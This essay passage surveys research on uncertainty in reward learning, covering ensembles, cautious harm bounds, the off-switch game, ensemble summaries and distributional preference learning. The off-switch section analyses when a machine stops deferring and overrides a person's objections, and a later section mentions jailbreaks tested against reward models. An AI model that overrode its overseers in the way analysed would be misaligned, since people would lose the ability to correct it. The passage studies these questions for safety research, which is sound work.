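Combining an ensemble's scores also gives the system a single number to maximize. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent's pursuit of a fixed reward for outcomes tends to end in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An average, a lowest score or a penalized score is also a fixed reward if it depends only on the outcome, so the theorem seems to cover these rules. Under the same conditions, random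 behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to good results.

### Equally good policies in a harder task

There is better evidence that a family helps when its members make different mistakes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate an expert taxi driver in a simulated city, where the taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a program that computes exact probabilities of success, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically in this task and always succeeded. They then gave more jobs to five of these networks that relied on different features of the situation. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

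| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 |
| Best of the five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, the majority vote among the five policies always succeeded, although two of them always failed and a third usually did. This is possible because the policies can make mistakes in different places, where the others outvote them. Voting clearly helps someone who can't tell in advance which policy is best. With eight jobs, only one policy ever succeeded, and the vote did worse than picking a policy at random.

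The taxi could still complete all ten jobs with certainty by combining actions that at least one of the five policies recommended. But finding the right combination required an exact model of the city. With human values, no similar program can check which of the recommended actions is right.

The experiment used one small task and one set of five networks, and the candidates were policies rather than reward functions. The researchers also knew what counted as success, so they could measure which rule worked.

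### Bounding the probability of harm

A majority can also be wrong about danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of several competing theories of the world is right, but that we don't know which. Following the majority could mean ignoring the theory that correctly predicts harm. Acting on the highest estimate of harm is safer, but then one absurd theory can block every action. They therefore take the highest estimate only among theories that are still plausible given the data.

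Suppose four theories give different estimates of the chance that an action causes harm.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 7.1%. The cautious estimate uses only some of the theories. Going down the list from the most probable, we keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability so far, including its own. With α = 0.05, we keep A, B and C, and the estimate is 40%. With α = 0.01, we also keep D, and the estimate rises to 90%. With α = 0.5, we keep only A, and the estimate is 1%.

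The guarantee depends on the true theory's prior probability. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set however much data arrives. The highest estimate in the set is then never lower than the true chance of harm. If the true theory's prior probability is one in a thousand, α must be below 0.00005 for 95% confidence.

A simpler rule is to multiply each theory's probability by its estimate of harm and use the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the table, that theory is C, with 40%. This rule eventually works if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, and no two theories predict the same data.

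The cautious set can protect against an ambiguity that data can't resolve. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether anyone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so their relative probability never changes. If α is small enough, both stay in the set, and the system can reject actions that tamper with the records before it has seen any tampering.

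The theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. If Alice chooses cake out of temptation but all the theories equate what she chooses with what she wants, the highest estimate of harm in the set may still be too low. Someone must define harm, though its interpretation may differ between theories. The calculation also requires accurate probabilities for all the theories, and Bengio and colleagues list errors in them among the unsolved problems.

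In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game exploded if a reward was above a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so 90% confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between worked about as well as using the average estimate of harm, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

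Even a perfect estimate can't make up for a lenient threshold. If the safeguard allows actions with a 10% chance of an explosion, and the agent takes 25 of them, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The basic idea of acting cautiously over a set of candidates that contains the truth is much older than this proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned against the worst of their sampled reward functions in 2017, and Bengio and colleagues describe one of their main results as a variant of a theorem from 2022. The newer work adds an explicit link between the size of the set and the level of confidence. As with the older methods, a set small enough to be useful may leave out the truth, while a large one makes almost everything look dangerous. The newer work also doesn't limit how far the estimated risk can exceed the true risk, which is the first open problem Bengio and colleagues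 list.

### Letting a person decide

An uncertain machine can also let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and give a person the chance to switch it off before it acts. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain exactly what that is.

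Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping has a value of 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person is informed, they allow the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, deferring to an informed person beats the robot's best alternative by the smaller of the expected benefit of allowing good actions (6 here) and the expected loss avoided by blocking bad ones (8 here).

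The table shows how the advantage changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Probability of +10 | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

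Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the robot prefers to act on its own once it is more than about 97% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think robots should always defer. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

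The robot must also believe that the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If it treats being switched off as a random event, deferring is never better than the best of its other options.

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty can make a machine defer for long. One objection is that the machine loses its reason to defer as it learns what people want. One reply is that a machine that has learned this no longer needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person may know important facts that the machine doesn't, so an off switch can be useful even if the machine knows the person's preferences exactly.

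The objection is stronger if the machine is certain and wrong. After 260 of Alice's choices, an observer who didn't allow for temptation became almost certain that she preferred cake. A machine with the same beliefs would see no benefit in asking her. If she tried to stop it from serving cake, it would probably conclude that she was making a mistake. It would stop deferring to her even though it still needed correcting.

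Designers could try to preserve the uncertainty by including more explanations, such as temptation. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, watching the person will never settle which is right. This partial identifiability makes deference last longer, because the machine still has a reason to ask. But a direct answer may settle the question, and the machine then has no more reason to defer on that point than one that was certain from the start. How long it defers therefore depends on which explanations the designers included and how informative they made a person's objections, not just on whether it started out uncertain.

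### When caution rules out every action

Suppose 99 candidates give an action a score of 10, one gives it −5, and all of them score doing nothing at 0. If the candidates are equally likely, the average for acting is 9.85, but the worst case is −5, so the worst-case rule selects doing nothing. With enough candidates, the rule can rule out every other action in this way. This could easily happen if any planner is allowed because, as Mindermann and Armstrong argue, every candidate reward function then has an exact opposite that fits the behaviour equally well.

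The result also depends on treating inaction as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried giving the robot's starting state the same value under every candidate, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Staying put is sensible when a robot faces unfamiliar terrain, but not when it is supposed to be bringing someone medicine.

Using regret instead of reward removes the special status of inaction. In the example, the worst-case regret is 5 for acting and 10 for doing nothing, so a machine choosing between them should act. This comparison works only if the candidates' scales are comparable. If the one dissenting candidate assigned the action −50, the machine would do nothing.

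Caution can worsen performance even when it doesn't stop the machine completely. Bajgar and colleagues' cautious planner, for example, barely improved its worst cases and earned less overall. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting excessive caution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, so that the agent has at least some actions it can treat as safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to dealing with misspecified rewards. But asking takes people's time. In the off-switch example, asking a perfect judge gains 2 when the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, but only 0.2 when it is 99% sure. If each interruption is as bad for the person as a loss of 0.5, the robot should ask in the first case and act in the second. About one in every hundred actions it takes at 99% confidence will then cause a loss of 20.

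## How to summarize many candidates, and how to tell doubt from disagreement

If all we know about a number m is that m² = 4, m could be 2 or −2. The average of these two solutions is 0, which isn't a solution. Similarly, if someone finds a thousand reward functions that fit the evidence and summarizes them by publishing only their average, that average may not fit the evidence.

Researchers who publish a few candidates instead have to choose which ones to show. Sambridge observed in *Geophysical inversion with a neighbourhood algorithm* that geophysicists who generate an ensemble of models often draw their conclusions from a small part of it, and sometimes from a single model.

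### Averages that fit nothing

Mills, Rudolph and Lekić (2025), in *Exploring and Summarizing Ensemble Solutions to Geophysical Inverse Problems*, studied electrical soundings, in which surveyors pass a current through the ground and use the voltages to infer how strongly the rock at each depth resists it. Their sampling method treated the number of layers, each layer's depth and resistance, and the size of the errors as unknown. It produced many models that explained the readings, but their average predicted the readings badly.

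The University of Maryland's *When the Average Isn't a Solution*, a summary by one of the labs involved, describes how this can happen. Every acceptable model might have a conductive layer either near the surface or deeper down, but never both. The average then shows both layers faintly. Using the median doesn't solve the problem. An earlier report on the same work, *Identifying Central Tendencies in Ensemble Solutions to Geophysical Inverse Problems* (2021), found that as noise increased, both the average and the median fitted the data much worse than the ensemble's members did.

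Sun (2021), in *Local estimators and Bayesian inverse problems with non-unique solutions*, gives an example with a single unknown, the refractive index of a disc. A measurement of 0.62 gave a posterior with two separate peaks.

| Summary | Refractive index | Predicted measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the whole posterior | 3.413 | 0.005 |
| Average of the lower cluster | 1.063 | 0.648 |
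| Average of the upper cluster | 4.973 | 0.614 |

Mills and colleagues recommend k-medoids, which summarizes an ensemble by a few of its own members instead of an average. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the computer picks k members of the ensemble as provisional centres. It assigns every other member to the nearest centre, then makes the new centre of each cluster the member with the smallest total distance to the rest. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The final centres are the medoids. Each is a model that the sampler accepted, so the analyst can report its misfit. In tests on artificial data, the medoids reproduced the true layers, while the average blurred them.

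The Maryland lab also recommends that analysts report the misfit of any model they present as representative. This takes one extra line in a paper and would reveal an average that fits poorly.

Clustering works best when the solutions form separate groups. In another of Sun's examples, the task is to locate a source of sound from a measurement at one point. Every location at the right distance from that point fits, so the solutions lie along an arc, and a few sample locations show only part of it. The solutions for the person who orders juice 73% of the time also form a line, d + e = 1, where d is the immediate advantage of juice over wine and e is the advantage per step of avoiding a hangover. It would be better to report this equation than to ask for two clusters, because the computer will produce two regardless, and readers may think that there are two distinct explanations.

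### Trees and nested sets

It is often hard to know how many candidates to show. In *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees*, Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024) let the reader choose how much detail to see. Their neural network takes a damaged image and produces a tree of possible restorations, each with a probability. In one test, they hid the top 70% of a handwritten digit. The root of the tree was a blurred average, its main branches were a 7 and a 9, and the branches below them showed different ways of writing each digit.

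The network learns by comparing the true image with the root, then with the root's branches, then with the branches of the closest one, and so on. At each level it adjusts mainly the closest branch, so different branches come to represent different possibilities. On 100 photographs of faces, the trees were about as accurate as those made by drawing 100 samples from an image generator and clustering them. The tree took one pass through a network, or about 7 milliseconds, while the alternatives took 100 to 457,000 passes. Splitting the possibilities in two and then in two again also represented rare ones better than splitting them into four at once, because a single split tends to use its clusters for the common cases.

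A tree would work well for summarizing why a person always takes the stairs. After three trips, its first level could group enjoyment of exercise and fear of lifts as "prefers the stairs", with a probability of 0.90, which is enough to predict the next trip. An employer who wants to move the person's office to the twentieth floor would look one level down, where the two explanations are separate.

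Every node in these trees is an average, as Nehme and colleagues acknowledge, so the upper nodes may not look like any real image. Nested medoids avoid this problem. *Measurement-limited learning of conformational heterogeneity in cryo-electron microscopy* (2026), on the varying shapes of molecules, starts with the most central medoid as its first representative. It then repeatedly adds the medoid that most reduces the total distance from all the medoids to their nearest representative. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so readers can stop at whatever size they like.

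The paper also uses a rule that adds whichever candidate is furthest from those already chosen. Unlike the first rule, which favours typical candidates, this one favours extreme ones. For rewards, that would make it more useful to someone worried about the worst case, but it would also pick the most absurd candidates.

### When an average reward still fits

In a linear problem, the average of two models that fit also fits. Inferring rewards is linear in this sense if the observer knows where actions lead and assumes the person's policy π is optimal.

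An action's advantage over following π is the difference between two expected returns. Each return is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on π, the transition probabilities and the discount rate, so the advantage is a weighted sum of the rewards too. If we mix two reward functions, with a share w of the first and 1 − w of the second, the advantage of action a in state s under the mixture is

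A(s, a) = w · A₁(s, a) + (1 − w) · A₂(s, a)

If both reward functions explain the behaviour, neither A₁ nor A₂ is positive for any action. Their weighted average isn't positive either, so π is also optimal under the mixture. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. It is also convex for a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, because the observed frequencies then fix the gaps between Q values, as in d + e = 1.

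This result covers only averages of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, so it doesn't contradict Choi and Kim's example, in which the posterior mean made that behaviour look like a mistake. A Bayesian posterior can also give some weight to reward functions under which the behaviour isn't optimal, and these can pull the average out of the feasible set.

Convexity makes the Maryland lab's check less useful for rewards, because an average can fit perfectly and still be a poor summary. Suppose the first candidate is d = 1 and e = 0, which describes someone who likes juice better. The second is d = −1 and e = 2, which describes someone who likes wine better but hates hangovers. Their average, d = 0 and e = 1, predicts the original choice exactly. But if wine no longer causes hangovers, the first candidate predicts that the person will order juice 73% of the time, the second predicts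 27%, and the average predicts 50%. The average describes someone with no preference between the drinks, although both candidates describe someone with a clear favourite.

Showing a medoid from each cluster would reveal the difference, provided the clusters reflect what the candidates imply. Suppose three candidates assign tea and coffee the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, 100). The first and third both rank tea one point above coffee, while the second ranks coffee above tea. Clustering the raw numbers would wrongly group the first two, because they are closest together. Clustering the candidates by the choices they lead to in the intended application avoids this.

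### When the person's errors are unknown too

The derivation above fails if the observer also has to infer how the person makes mistakes. Suppose someone chooses juice over wine 73% of the time, and neither drink has after-effects. Then β times the gap in value between juice and wine must equal 1. Both could be 1, or both could be −1, which would describe someone who prefers wine but tends to pick the worse option. Averaging these two explanations gives a gap of 0 and a β of 0, which predicts that the person chooses juice only 50% of the time.

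Ruling out negative values of β makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. A gap of 0.5 with β = 2 fits, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. Averaging the two gives a gap of 1.25 and β = 1.25, which together predict juice 83% of the time.

An unknown discount rate causes a similar problem in the original example with hangovers. The values d = −1 and e = 2 fit if the discount rate is 0.5, and d = 10 and e = −1 fit if it is 0.9. Averaging each number across these two explanations gives d = 4.5, e = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.7, which together predict juice more than 99% of the time.

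Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove a related result for a method that infers rewards and annotators' reliability together. If we hold reliability fixed, the misfit is a convex function of the rewards, so the average of two good answers is at least as good as the worse of them. The same is true of reliability if we hold the rewards fixed, but not necessarily when both vary.

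An observer should therefore average reward functions only if they share the same model of the person. A summary should also keep each reward function together with its assumed errors, since a gap of −1 explains a preference for juice only if the person tends to choose badly. Reporting the misfit does help here, because it exposes the bad averages.

### One hesitant person or two kinds of people

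So far, the candidates have been different guesses about one person. But AI developers usually collect comparisons from many people, who may want different things. Suppose 100 people each choose between juice and wine once, and 73 choose juice. One explanation is that they all mildly prefer juice and sometimes make mistakes. Another is that 73 of them would always choose juice and 27 would always choose wine. In both cases, a standard reward model assigns juice a reward 1 higher than wine, even though nobody in the second case has that mild preference.

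Asking everyone a second time would show which explanation is right, but collecting more anonymous answers of this kind never would. If everyone follows the Boltzmann rule independently each time, the probability that a person gives the same answer twice is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If the groups have fixed tastes, everyone gives the same answer twice. Developers can't make this comparison unless they record who gave which answer.

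Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data given to the reward model. It can be who is answering, the instructions they received, or a passing mood or mistake. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

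Suppose a canteen with 100 customers has to choose one dish. Sixty like pizza best, then curry, then reheated curry. The other 40 like curry best, then reheated curry, then pizza. The table shows each dish's average share of comparisons won.

| Dish | Only pizza and curry | All three dishes | All three, if pizza lovers lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Curry | 40% | 70% | 40% |
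| Reheated curry | – | 20% | 50% |

Adding reheated curry changes the winner from pizza to curry, although nobody prefers reheated curry to fresh. The pizza lovers can make pizza win again by claiming to like reheated curry better than fresh. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. Suppose information about a grant for poorer students is 1 unit worse than other content for 80% of users and 10 units better for the rest. Including it is better by 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from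 comparisons like these, however many there are.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Distributional preference learning makes the hidden context visible by giving each answer a range of scores. One version of the network outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If A and B have averages of 2 and 1, and both standard deviations are 1, people prefer A 76% of the time. If B's standard deviation is 5, the figure falls to 58%. An answer whose results are more erratic than its average score would suggest therefore gets a wide distribution. The other version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores.

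The researchers tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which people had compared chatbot answers, choosing the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The network's input didn't show which instruction applied. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first version's figure was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data, 0.77 with only the harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. The second version's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Each version's figure was lowest with both kinds of data, so both detected the hidden instruction. But the two versions gave such different figures for the same data that the figures mean little on their own.

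The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it identified the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt. The cautious versions judge each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution, at the first percentile.

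| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

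Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. Both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did until the researchers added caution. In the best case, adding caution lowered the rate to roughly half the standard model's. These tests were of reward models, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

This form of caution lets a small group with a strong objection block an answer. That is useful when the objection is that the answer is dangerous. But the chatbot for students would still leave out the grant, because the grant's lowest score is −1 and the lowest score for other content is 0.

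In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023), Hadfield-Menell said the method's main use is detection. High variance should prompt developers to look more closely at their data and perhaps record more of the context. But they can't infer the cause from the variance alone, because random mistakes, conflicting instructions and real differences in values can all widen the distribution.

### Unreliable annotators and different values

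Liu and colleagues try to separate people's reliability from what they want. They assume that everyone shares the same reward function r, and that a person with characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) · (r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ(x) is the person's reliability, which plays the role of β. The algorithm alternates between improving its estimate of the rewards while holding reliability fixed and doing the reverse. Separating the two requires assuming that part of the formula for σ is known, because choices alone can't determine the scale or signs of the rewards and reliability.

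The method also gives confidence intervals. In simulations, the intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time, as intended. Their average length fell from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600, as it should when more evidence reduces doubt.

But the simulated people did share one reward function. Suppose instead that younger people choose juice 73% of the time and older people choose wine 73% of the time. The model can fit this perfectly with a gap of 1 in favour of juice, a reliability of 1 for younger people and a reliability of −1 for older people. This fit implies that older people want juice but choose badly, and more data would only increase the model's confidence in that explanation. A model in which the two groups have different tastes and are equally reliable fits just as well. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's problem applied to a group instead of one person.

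In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, that people agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. Everyone might agree on which of two car journeys is safer, for example, but not on how much speed to give up for safety. People compare courses of events on each value separately and then overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, updates the weights and the shared meanings, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each group, and people compare examples of the resulting behaviour.

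They tested it on simulated people in two small worlds. In the first, firefighters had to balance professional conduct against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm sorted 15 people with five different sets of weights into four or five groups, and the groups' reward functions matched their members' preferences in an average of 96.8% of new comparisons. In the second, a car had to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The algorithm sorted 28 people with 14 sets of weights into only four to six groups, with 90.8% agreement.

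An earlier version, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, agreed with the firefighters 91.5% of the time, almost as often as the new one. But its policies were useless. By the researchers' measure, the largest loss from using the learned policies instead of the best ones was 46.7 for the earlier version and 0.17 for the new one. A group's reward function can therefore predict what its members say about past events and still produce bad policies.

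Finding fewer groups than there are sets of weights isn't necessarily an error, because the algorithm is designed to merge similar sets to keep the summary short. But a high average can hide that the summary fits a minority poorly. If a summary agrees with 95 people on 98% of comparisons and with 5 people on only half, the average is still 95.6%. It would be safer to report the fit for each group, or for the person the summary fits worst, as well as the average.

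### What each kind of spread calls for

Suppose a host is cooking for one guest and thinks there is a 60% chance that the guest prefers pizza and a 40% chance that they prefer curry. The host can find out by asking. The canteen has the same percentages, but asking all 100 customers again will only confirm that 60 prefer pizza and 40 prefer curry. Serving only pizza there will certainly disappoint 40 people, whereas a host who guesses pizza only risks disappointing the guest.

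A spread that persists as data accumulate may still reflect doubt rather than disagreement. Watching someone take the stairs more often can't show whether they enjoy exercise or fear lifts, but watching them choose between the escalator and the lift a few times could. Random variation in choices can also look like disagreement. If 100 people with identical tastes each choose juice 73% of the time and wine otherwise, an observer who asks each of them once may mistake the 27 or so who choose wine for a separate group.

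People who disagree don't always have to compromise. The canteen can serve both dishes, just as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' algorithm learns a policy for each group. When everyone has to share one outcome, somebody must choose a rule for weighing people's preferences against each other. Suppose the customers value the dishes as follows.

| Customers | Pizza | Curry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 pizza lovers | 6 | 5 |
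| 40 curry lovers | 0 | 5 |

A majority vote selects pizza. Maximizing the average score selects curry, by 5 to 3.6, and so does maximizing the score of whoever is worst off. Learning more about what the customers like would not show which of these rules is fair.

The average also requires a common scale. If we multiply the pizza lovers' scores by 10, the averages become 36 for pizza and 32 for curry, so pizza wins. We can't tell from people's choices which scale is right, because someone who always picks pizza may care about it a great deal or may just be consistent.

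Asking people how much they care doesn't solve this either, once they know their answers will decide what everyone eats, because a customer who exaggerates may get a better lunch. The single guest has every reason to answer the host honestly.
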